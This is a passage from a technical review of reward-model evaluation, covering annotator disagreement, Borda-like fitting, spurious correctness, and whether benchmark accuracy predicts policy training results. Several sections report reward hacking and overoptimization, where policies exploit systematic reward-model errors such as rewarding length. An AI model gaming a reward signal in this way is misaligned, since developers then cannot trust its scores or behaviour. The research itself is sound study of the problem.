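For $a = 0.73$ this gives $p \approx 0.84$. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would score about 84% against labels from single annotators. A model with no information about the annotator could beat that only by luck.

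The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard, but they aren't. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of the items and the rest are coin tosses. Two people still agree 73% of the time ($0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.5$), but the perfect predictor now scores only 73%. Other mixtures of easy and hard items fall between these two cases, so if the agreement rate is 73%, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

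*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound and concludes that its own model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. That conclusion holds only if either answer is equally likely to be chosen on the disputed items. If all items are equally hard, the upper bound against single labels is about 83%, which puts the model 17 points below it rather than six. The best reward model's 77.3% on the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE could also be close to the limit or several points below it, depending on how often visitors to that site agree with each other.

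More votes per item narrow the range. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments on AI-generated graphics, has five raters for each pair. On average, 74.1% of a pair's raters agreed with the majority. A model that chose correctly on every clear pair and guessed on the split ones would score 76.7%, which implies that raters were split on nearly half the pairs.

Another approach is to ask new people to predict an old choice. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had annotators review choices programmers had made while working. The annotators' majority matched the programmer on 25 of 30 code completions, 21 of 30 chat answers and 20 of 30 edits. Thirty items are too few to estimate a ceiling precisely, but the results suggest that a score of 70% on such choices might be quite good.

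None of this limits scores where a program can settle which answer is right, as with the precise instructions in RewardBench 2.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments behind the combined labels published with two collections. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia collection, has about 12,000 with three to five. After setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, the researchers found that annotators favoured different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement on the unfiltered judgments, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

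They then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to a pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| How to format it | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer, which annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

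One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server," referring to a database program. One answer introduced itself as a reliable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. An annotator could reasonably prefer either. Most of the disagreements the researchers describe aren't mistakes, though assigning causes to them took judgment, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

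Some disagreement does come from haste or close calls. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how annotators read before they chose, and found that those who reread text were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree. Both readings of the label are therefore partly right, but a majority label looks the same in either case.

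Reward models trained on such labels treat pairs of answers that deeply divide annotators much like pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and measured how far apart it scored the two answers in new pairs. The average difference was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where some strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 where most called a tie. A policy trained on these scores would learn one side's taste almost as strongly as it learned to avoid a plain error.

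### What fitting does to a divided population

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a reward model learns from people who want different things. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which criterion they applied.

Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of choices that favour answer $a$ over answer $b$. The main theorem concerns the usual Bradley–Terry fit, with unlimited data and with pairs drawn evenly from all the answers. The fitted model then ranks answers by their average share of wins:

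$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers. This is a form of the *Borda count*, an old voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks it. The reason is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change in any answer's score $r(a)$ makes no difference, and that requires

$$\sum_{b\neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b)$$

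The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. Since predicted wins rise with the score, the answer with more wins gets the higher score.

Take three answers to one prompt. Of the people asked, 55% rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. A beats each rival 55% of the time, for an average of 0.55. B beats A 45% of the time and C always, for an average of 0.725. C averages 0.225. The fitted model therefore puts B first, with scores of about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. Its predictions match the total wins of every answer but are wrong for every pair:

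| Comparison | Share of people | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 37% |
| A beats C | 55% | 73% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

In a benchmark that labels A and B by majority preference, the label favours A, so the model is marked wrong for ranking B higher. Yet 45% of people like A least and nobody likes B least, so a developer who has to give everyone the same answer might well choose B. The model's ranking differs from the label only because it uses a different voting rule. The ranking also depends on C, since the same method would have put A first if people had compared only A and B.

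Siththaranjan and colleagues also show when a preference label can be treated as a noisy reading of one ranking, with the fitted model ordering answers by their average value to people. This holds if hidden context adds random error to each answer's value, independently and with the same distribution. The condition fails when some answers divide people more than others do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US scheme for students from low-income families. For the minority, that information may decide whether they can afford to go. Users' choices show that most people prefer the answer without it, but not how much it matters to the others. They prove that no learning method can always recover average value from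 comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Unlike in the theorem's setting, prompts in real collections often have only two answers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts in its HelpSteer3 training data had only one pair of answers. For those prompts, average wins and the majority vote coincide. A Borda-like effect could still arise if the reward model generalizes from similar answers to other prompts, but the theorem doesn't establish how strong it would be.

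An experiment with real labels shows the effect of hidden criteria. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the mixture, then tested the models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful help.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
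|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without saying which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The team's alternative gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of one number. The spread is wide where the labels conflict, so a cautious developer can rank answers by its low end. With one version of the method, ranking this way cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. The mixed labels therefore still held evidence of the conflict between the two criteria, which a single score had hidden.

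### Right choices for wrong reasons

A reward model can also agree with a sound label for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic, and the other lectures the user on the amygdala. A generative reward model picks the sympathetic answer, but only because that answer has bullet points.

They call this *spurious correctness* and define it as a share of the model's right choices. For item $i$, let $l_i$ be the label, $\hat{l}_i$ the model's choice, and $v_i$ a mark of 1 if the model's written reasons match a reference explanation and 0 if they don't:

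$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i \text{ and } v_i = 0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i]}$$

A stricter measure, the fidelity score, is the share of all items on which both the choice and the reasons are right. It equals accuracy multiplied by $1 - \text{S-Corr}$.

Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote the reference explanations. HelpSteer3's annotators had to justify their choices, so Gemini-3-Pro merged their comments into one explanation. RewardBench 2 and PPE include no reasons, so Gemini-3-Pro was given the label and explained why that answer had won. It also checked each model's reasons, by picking out the decisive points in the reference and passing the reasons only if they named those points explicitly.

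Two generative reward models with almost the same accuracy turned out to be very different:

| Benchmark | RRM-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | RRM-32B, S-Corr | Qwen3-14B, S-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE votes | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO in two runs, one using Qwen3-14B as the reward model and the other using RRM-32B. The policy earned +1 when the reward model preferred its answer to one from another language model, and −1 when it did not or when the answer was much too long. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and general conversation rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the average collapsed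 during training.

Accuracy did not predict that reward hacking, but RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in size and training as well as in the reasons they give. In a second experiment, Lai and colleagues controlled for these differences by training further reward models from Qwen3-14B with the same data and settings. One earned a reward whenever its choice matched the label. The other, trained with the R-Align method, earned a reward only if its reasons also passed the check, which the team ran with a cheaper model, GPT-OSS-120B.

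| Reward model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on labels | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained on labels and reasons (R-Align) | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on labels alone made the reward model's choices slightly better but its reasons worse. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the policy also scored higher on average when the reward model was trained with R-Align (59.7) than when it was trained on labels alone (57.6). The gains came mostly from tests of general conversation, and the policy trained with the smaller R-Align model fell from 32.0 to 26.9 on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

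Across seven reward models, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.947 with the policy's average score, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. Much of that gap comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still has a clearer lead on the other two benchmarks (0.81 against 0.66, and 0.92 against 0.65). Fidelity, which scores a reward model's reasons, therefore seems to predict training results better than accuracy, which scores its choices, though six models are too few to tell by how much.

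A larger concern is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the references and did the checking. It has the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other two benchmarks, so the measure may partly reward reasoning that resembles Gemini-3-Pro's. The problem is worst for PPE, where Gemini-3-Pro's own choices matched only 62.7% of the votes, so on more than a third of the items it had to write a justification for a choice that differed from its own.

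Lai and colleagues compared the checker, Gemini-3-Pro, with human judges on 53 HelpSteer3 items that Qwen3-14B had judged correctly. Measured against the human verdicts, Gemini-3-Pro achieved an F1 score of 0.9044, where 1 would mean that it flagged exactly the same items. This supports using it to match reasons to references. It doesn't show that the references contain the original annotators' actual reasons, although the HelpSteer3 references do derive from those annotators' comments.

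There may also be more than one good reason for a choice. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that people judging whether one sentence follows from another rely on different kinds of reasoning. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) found that the same annotator sometimes gave the text and image versions of an item the same label for different reasons. Lai and colleagues accept the point in principle but reply that the strongest models rarely miss the reference, which suggests that good judges converge. Some of that convergence could again come from resemblance to Gemini.

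Two teams at Alibaba avoided much of this problem by comparing models' critiques with ones written by people. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues found that 26.1% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's correct choices on HelpSteer3 were based on flawed critiques. Lai and colleagues report 12.4% for the same model and dataset, so the rate depends heavily on how the critiques are judged. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice having only two options, since a model that guesses will be right half the time, whereas a wrong method in mathematics seldom leads to the right answer.

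In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments into separate points and measured how many of them a model found. The best of 19 language models found only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini found barely half as many of the annotators' points as o3 did. In one item, a user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. o3-mini credited the better answer for its emoji and for stating that it kept to the limit, while o3 detected that the other answer exceeded the limit.

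A second person wouldn't list all the same points either, so 40% is hard to judge without a human score for comparison. The comparison between training methods is more informative. Training on labels alone lowered the share of points found from 25% to 21%, and adding the human reasons raised it to 37%. After label-only training, 62% of the model's stated reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. A policy trained with the reason-based reward model also did better on creative writing, scoring 69.1% against 62.0%. These results use human reasons and agree with R-Align's, so Gemini's habits are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

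### How much cleaner labels would mend

Defenders of labelled choices can answer that most of this comes from poor data, and they have good evidence for part of that claim. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues raised weighted kappa on helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706 by clarifying the guidelines, reviewing the work and removing unreliable annotators and outlying ratings. Dropping the most disputed answers raised it to 0.791. In the process, they discarded about half of all annotations.

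A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the remaining 10,681 pairs scored 88.8 on RewardBench. The same base model scored 79.1 when trained on Open Assistant, a volunteer-made collection, and 73.9 when trained on HH-RLHF. The collections also differ in their prompts and answers, so clean labels can't explain the whole difference. But *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that cleaner labels also led to better results in a simulation that changed only the label noise.

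Extra annotators and discussion also raise agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labellers. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctorates ranked research reports, and their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after they discussed the cases. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also persuade someone to give up a reasonable minority view.

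These measures reduce random error. If all items were equally hard and two people agreed 73% of the time, labeling each item by the majority of three votes would raise the accuracy ceiling from 84% to about 93%.

Adding annotators or filtering out contested pairs doesn't resolve disagreement in a divided population. A thousand annotators could measure a 55–45 split precisely, but the label would still record only that A won. Filtering hides the split by removing the pair. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of subjectivity or personal preference as well as misunderstanding, but their cut-off removes pairs in either case. Publishing the individual votes would require no extra annotation and would show which labels are contested. It would be even better to know who cast each vote or what standard they used.

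Cleaner labels also don't stop a reward model from choosing the right answer for bad reasons. HelpSteer3 is among the most carefully filtered preference datasets, yet RRM-32B's reasons failed the check on 59% of its correct choices there. Recording people's reasons helps, but it costs more, and a language model can't easily replace the people who supply them. In a trial with 49 critiques, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that Gemini-2.5-Pro could tell sound critiques from flawed ones 73% of the time on its own, but 92% of the time when it compared their main points with a human critique. GPT-5-mini improved from 49% to 86%.

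### Recovering the criteria behind old choices

Developers already have millions of labels without reasons, so several teams have tried to work out the criteria afterwards. Mittal and colleagues' method, TRACE, begins by having a language model describe how the two answers in each pair differ. It merges these descriptions with criteria from human annotators into a short rubric. A language model then compares the two answers on each criterion, giving $s_k = 1$ if the second answer is better, −1 if the first is, and 0 if they are equal. Finally, a logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the recorded choices:

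$$P(\text{second answer chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k s_k\Big)$$

A large positive $\beta_k$ means that people tended to choose the answer that did better on criterion $k$. Fitting the same equation to an automatic judge's choices shows where its weights differ from people's. Mittal and colleagues found eight such differences across code completion, editing and chat. In chat, for instance, judges favoured longer explanations of code, while programmers favoured shorter ones. Similar earlier methods include VibeCheck, which also uses language models to propose the differences, and WIMHF, which looks for them in the numerical representations of the answers.

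The weights describe associations, so a criterion can get credit for something else that tends to accompany it. They also depend on a language model's judgment of every pair on every criterion.

Asking annotators for their reasons avoids some of the guesswork. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected a written justification with each choice and used a language model to sort the justifications by the factors they mentioned. Besides the attributes that HelpSteer2 already rated, 90.1% mentioned closely related factors, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views. The paper credits the low figures for style and agreement to its instructions to focus on substance, but people may also leave out reasons that they were told not to use.

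Both approaches usually produce one set of weights for everybody, which can leave out the criteria on which people differ. A criterion's average weight can be near zero because nobody cares about it, or because many people care and want opposite things. Jia and colleagues sorted the criteria that GPT-4o had proposed for Arena choices into two groups by meaning. The groups bore no relation to whether a criterion favoured the winning or the losing answer, because some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity. In HelpSteer2's ratings, an answer's verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with its helpfulness, against 0.94 for correctness, so a regression would probably give length almost no weight. Yet length played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined.

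## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result of training

The flaws of preference labels would matter less if agreement with them still identified the reward models that produce good policies. Developers use benchmarks largely to avoid having to train a policy with each reward model to find out. In the R-Align experiments, accuracy did not predict a collapse during training, and on Personalized RewardBench it was only loosely related to the results, but those tests covered just seven and six reward models, respectively. Larger tests show that accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among finished answers. For training, it mainly helps to rule out bad reward models and is little help in choosing among the rest.

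### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested how well 113 reward models, with widely varying RewardBench 2 scores, could select answers. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests, covering mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual recall, precise instructions and general chat. For each reward model, the researchers graded only the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average grade of its selected answers was 0.87.

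Accuracy in the Factuality domain tracked the grades most closely, and accuracy in the mathematics domain predicted results on the mathematics and programming tests especially well. Accuracy in Focus and Ties was less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

A high correlation makes sense here because best-of-N selection depends only on which answer ranks first, and four-way accuracy measures nearly the same thing. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but not always for training.

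The correlation of 0.87 depends on the wide range of reward models. For the 14 reasonably good ones that Malik and colleagues also used in training, the published scores give a correlation of 0.65. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger policies got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice among them mattered less, and results on the seven tests were no longer correlated with each other. The benchmark is therefore most useful for selection when the answers differ a lot in quality.

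### Seventeen training runs

Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO using each of 17 reward models, then averaged each trained policy's results on nine tests. They tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint. The policy scored 54.1 before training. An existing version trained with DPO, on labels that many of the 17 reward models also used, scored 60.3.

Nine of the reward models were built from the policy or a later version of it, and their training labels included the collection that supplied the PPO prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies they were used to train all finished between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. Higher benchmark scores therefore did not lead to better policies in these runs. Within this group, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result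 is −0.26, compared with 0.71 for best-of-16.

The other eight runs show what did matter, and the table compares some of them with two from the first group. The last two columns average different tests, so their numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model grew out of | Training labels | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (the policy) | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
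| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The first and third rows are almost a controlled comparison, because both reward models were trained on the same labels with the same settings but from different starting points. The Llama-based one scored higher on the benchmark and was better at picking answers, yet PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.3 for the other. PPO with a second Llama-based reward model with the same settings improved the policy by 1.7 points. The gap remained when the team repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

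Malik and colleagues describe this as a difference of lineage, though the two models are closely related. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. Reward models from an unrelated family might do even worse, but the team left them out because they split text into tokens differently, which complicates PPO. Training labels with the wrong kind of prompts also hurt, though less, as the fourth row shows.

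The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three reward models trained on reversed labels. Those three models inflate the first figure, much as they inflated the correlations between benchmarks. The second figure is negative because the highest-scoring models were the Llama-based ones, which worked poorly with this policy. A different choice of 14 models could give a different figure, so −0.72 is not evidence that accuracy does harm.

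Changing the benchmark doesn't help. Frick and colleagues designed Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) with training in mind. In their own experiment, they trained policies with different reward models and had visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the answers, which measures what users want more directly than a set of public tests does. But on the 14 models in Malik and colleagues' runs, accuracy on PPE's crowd votes has a correlation of −0.29 with the PPO results, and accuracy on its correctness items has a correlation of −0.72.

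### Experiments with a known true reward

Public tests measure only some of what makes an answer good. To measure the rest, many researchers replace human judgment with a second reward model, called the "gold" model, whose scores they treat as the truth. The reward model under test is a proxy for the gold model. This setup lets researchers observe the effects of *overoptimization*. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the proxy's score almost always keeps rising during training, while the true score rises for a while and then often begins to fall.

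Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from one base model by reversing different shares of the training labels. Each took a turn as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For every pair the researchers compared a policy $\pi$ optimized for the proxy with a policy $\pi^*$ optimized for the gold model:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

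Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If training on the gold model raises the average from 1 to 3, and training on the proxy raises it from 1 to 2.5, the ratio is 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the fraction of the improvement lost by using the proxy, which they call policy regret.

Accuracy on RewardBench's prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.753 with this ratio for best-of-N selection and 0.610 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy still gave quite different results. These correlations are probably higher than a developer could expect, because the ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in how many of their labels were wrong. The differences in starting model and prompts that made the benchmark's predictions unreliable for Malik and colleagues were absent here.

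Wen and colleagues also worked out what the relation would be in a simple ideal case. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent random noise, both following bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$. Then accuracy determines $s$, the share of any advantage in the proxy's score that is real:

$$s = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(\text{Acc} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

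In this formula $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, and they solved the relation numerically rather than with the formula. At 60% accuracy, about a tenth of an answer's advantage on the proxy is real. At 75% it is half, and at 90% it is nine tenths. So an answer that scores ten points above average on a proxy with 75% accuracy has a true score that is, on average, five points above average.

Real proxies departed from this curve. With one gold model, true scores hardly fell however hard the researchers optimized, but with another they dropped for nearly every proxy, including ones about as accurate as those in the first case. Random noise can't cause such a drop, because under the formula a higher proxy score always means a higher true score on average. The drop requires systematic errors, such as scoring long answers too high, which a policy can learn to exploit.

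Wen and colleagues tried several changes to the test items to close the gap between benchmark accuracy and training results. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Taking the answers from the policy itself didn't reliably help. The quality of the answers mattered more. The most useful items paired a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. This fits how PPO works, because an improving policy soon stops writing poor answers and the reward model then has to tell good ones apart. Many benchmark items instead pair a sound answer with one that contains an obvious fault.

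Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, judged test designs by how well they predict the degree of overoptimization. They chose this measure because it depends on how the training signal changes as the policy improves, as well as on how well the reward model matches human preferences. They recommend three features:

- The chosen and rejected answers should differ in correctness and in as little else as possible.
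- Each reward model should face many comparisons, across a wide range of chosen and rejected answers.
- The answers should come from a variety of language models.

RewardBench 2 follows much of this advice, with several wrong answers per prompt and a wide pool of language models. But most of its prompts have only one right answer, so it rarely tests whether a reward model can tell a very good answer from a good one.

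Kim and colleagues found that benchmark designs that correlated extremely well with overoptimization correlated less well with some kinds of downstream performance. They therefore advise treating their measure of overoptimization as a tool rather than as the goal. A reward model could resist overoptimization simply because the policy learns very little from it, and a developer wouldn't want a benchmark to give such a model a high score.

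### Scores that are too close together

Razin and colleagues identified a reason why even perfect accuracy isn't enough for training. Accuracy depends on the order of the scores, but the policy learns from the distances between them. They measure these distances with *reward variance*, which for a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$ equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers that the policy might write:

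$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

If the likely answers all get nearly the same score, changing their probabilities hardly changes the expected reward, so the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the variance of the scores. Shrinking every gap between scores tenfold cuts the variance a hundredfold, which raises this minimum time about 4.6 times. They also prove that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly later in training.

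For example, two reward models can rank the same four answers identically even though the second model's scores are ten times closer together. RLOO, the training method in most of these experiments, subtracts the average of the other three scores from each score. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four and divides the result by their standard deviation.

| Answer | Model A, score | Model B, score | A in RLOO | B in RLOO | A in GRPO | B in GRPO |
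|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Second | 2 | 1.55 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 | 1.45 | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0 | 1.35 | −2.00 | −0.20 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

Under RLOO, Model B gives a policy gradient that points in the right direction but is only a tenth as large. GRPO removes this difference by normalizing the scores, which solves the simplest form of the problem, where one model's scores are the same as another's but scaled down by a constant factor. The theorem assumes that training uses unnormalized scores, so it doesn't cover GRPO.

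Normalization can't help when scores are exactly equal, as they often are when a generative model rates answers from 1 to 10, because the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no training signal. Normalization also magnifies small gaps, whether or not they reflect real differences in quality. FsfairX, the reward model from the Schrödinger's cat example, gave 4.48 to the right answer, 4.47 to the wrong one and 4.66 to a longer wrong one. In GRPO these scores become advantages of −0.65, −0.76 and +1.41, so a difference of less than 0.2 points would train the policy towards the longer wrong answer as strongly as a much larger difference would. With GRPO, a reward model that barely separates the answers no longer slows training down, but it needs to rank them correctly even when their scores are very close.

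In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold model and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference collection. They trained five reward models, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy's own answers. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but squeezed the scores closer together. They put all the models' scores on a common overall scale, so the differences in variance below don't come from different units.

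| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the true score, given by ArmoRM, faster than training on ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, though, the true score levelled off sooner with the proxies and could start to fall.

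After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both sets of answers. The negative correlation is due in large part to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, and the sample was only six reward models. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. A policy learns quickly from a reward model with high variance but low accuracy, though it may learn the wrong things.

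A second experiment with published reward models illustrates that danger. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the best either, and the best one changed with the policy. One possible reason is that reward variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write. A reward model may separate one policy's answers clearly and give nearly equal scores to all of another's. This could also explain the effect of lineage in the PPO runs, although testing it directly would require measuring the variance in those runs.

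### Errors that hurt and errors that help

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors do no damage and a few speed up learning. Their analysis begins with a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. The higher the logit, the more probable the answer. During training, an answer's logit changes at the rate

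$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $V$ the policy's average score. An answer gains if it scores above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

Suppose a policy asked for a proof writes a complete one 1% of the time, one with a gap 30% of the time, and nonsense otherwise. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.44. The complete proof's logit rises at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$, while the logit of the proof with a gap rises at $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.37$, about 26 times faster. The policy soon writes proofs with gaps almost every time, and its average reward approaches 0.8. Learning then stalls because the complete proof has a tiny probability and its reward is only slightly above average.

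Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the proof with a gap −1. The average falls to −0.98, and the complete proof is the only answer that scores above it. The policy moves towards it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They sort errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Effect on training |
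|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy may get stuck on it |
| A wrong score is still below the policy's average | Usually harmless, because the answer gains no probability |
| The answer is one the policy almost never writes | Harmless, because it has almost no influence |
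| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can be helpful, because the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

The theorem about mediocre answers assumes that making one answer more probable doesn't change the logits of the others. In a real language model, a proof with a gap shares most of its steps with a complete one, so learning the first may help the model learn the second. Shang and colleagues extend the theory to such cases and find that a mediocre answer need not slow learning if it resembles the best one, but delays it further if it moves the model in the opposite direction.

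The effect also appeared in a real language model trained with GRPO. Each prompt carried two constraints that a program could check. In one version of the task, the answer had to begin with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. When the policy received half a point for each constraint, it learned only the easier one. When it received a point only for meeting both, it learned both in about half the runs. In the rest it learned neither, because too few of its answers scored. If the policy met the two constraints about equally often at the start of training, it usually learned both under either scheme.

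### A measure that ignores harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build *harm-aware accuracy*. In its simplest form, a pair counts as right if

$$r(x,y^{r}) < \max\big\{\,r(x,y^{c}),\ \bar V(x)\,\big\}$$

where $y^c$ is the chosen answer, $y^r$ the rejected one and $\bar V(x)$ the average score of ten answers that the policy writes to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 3. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. If the policy's own answers average 4, harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would steer the policy away from both answers.

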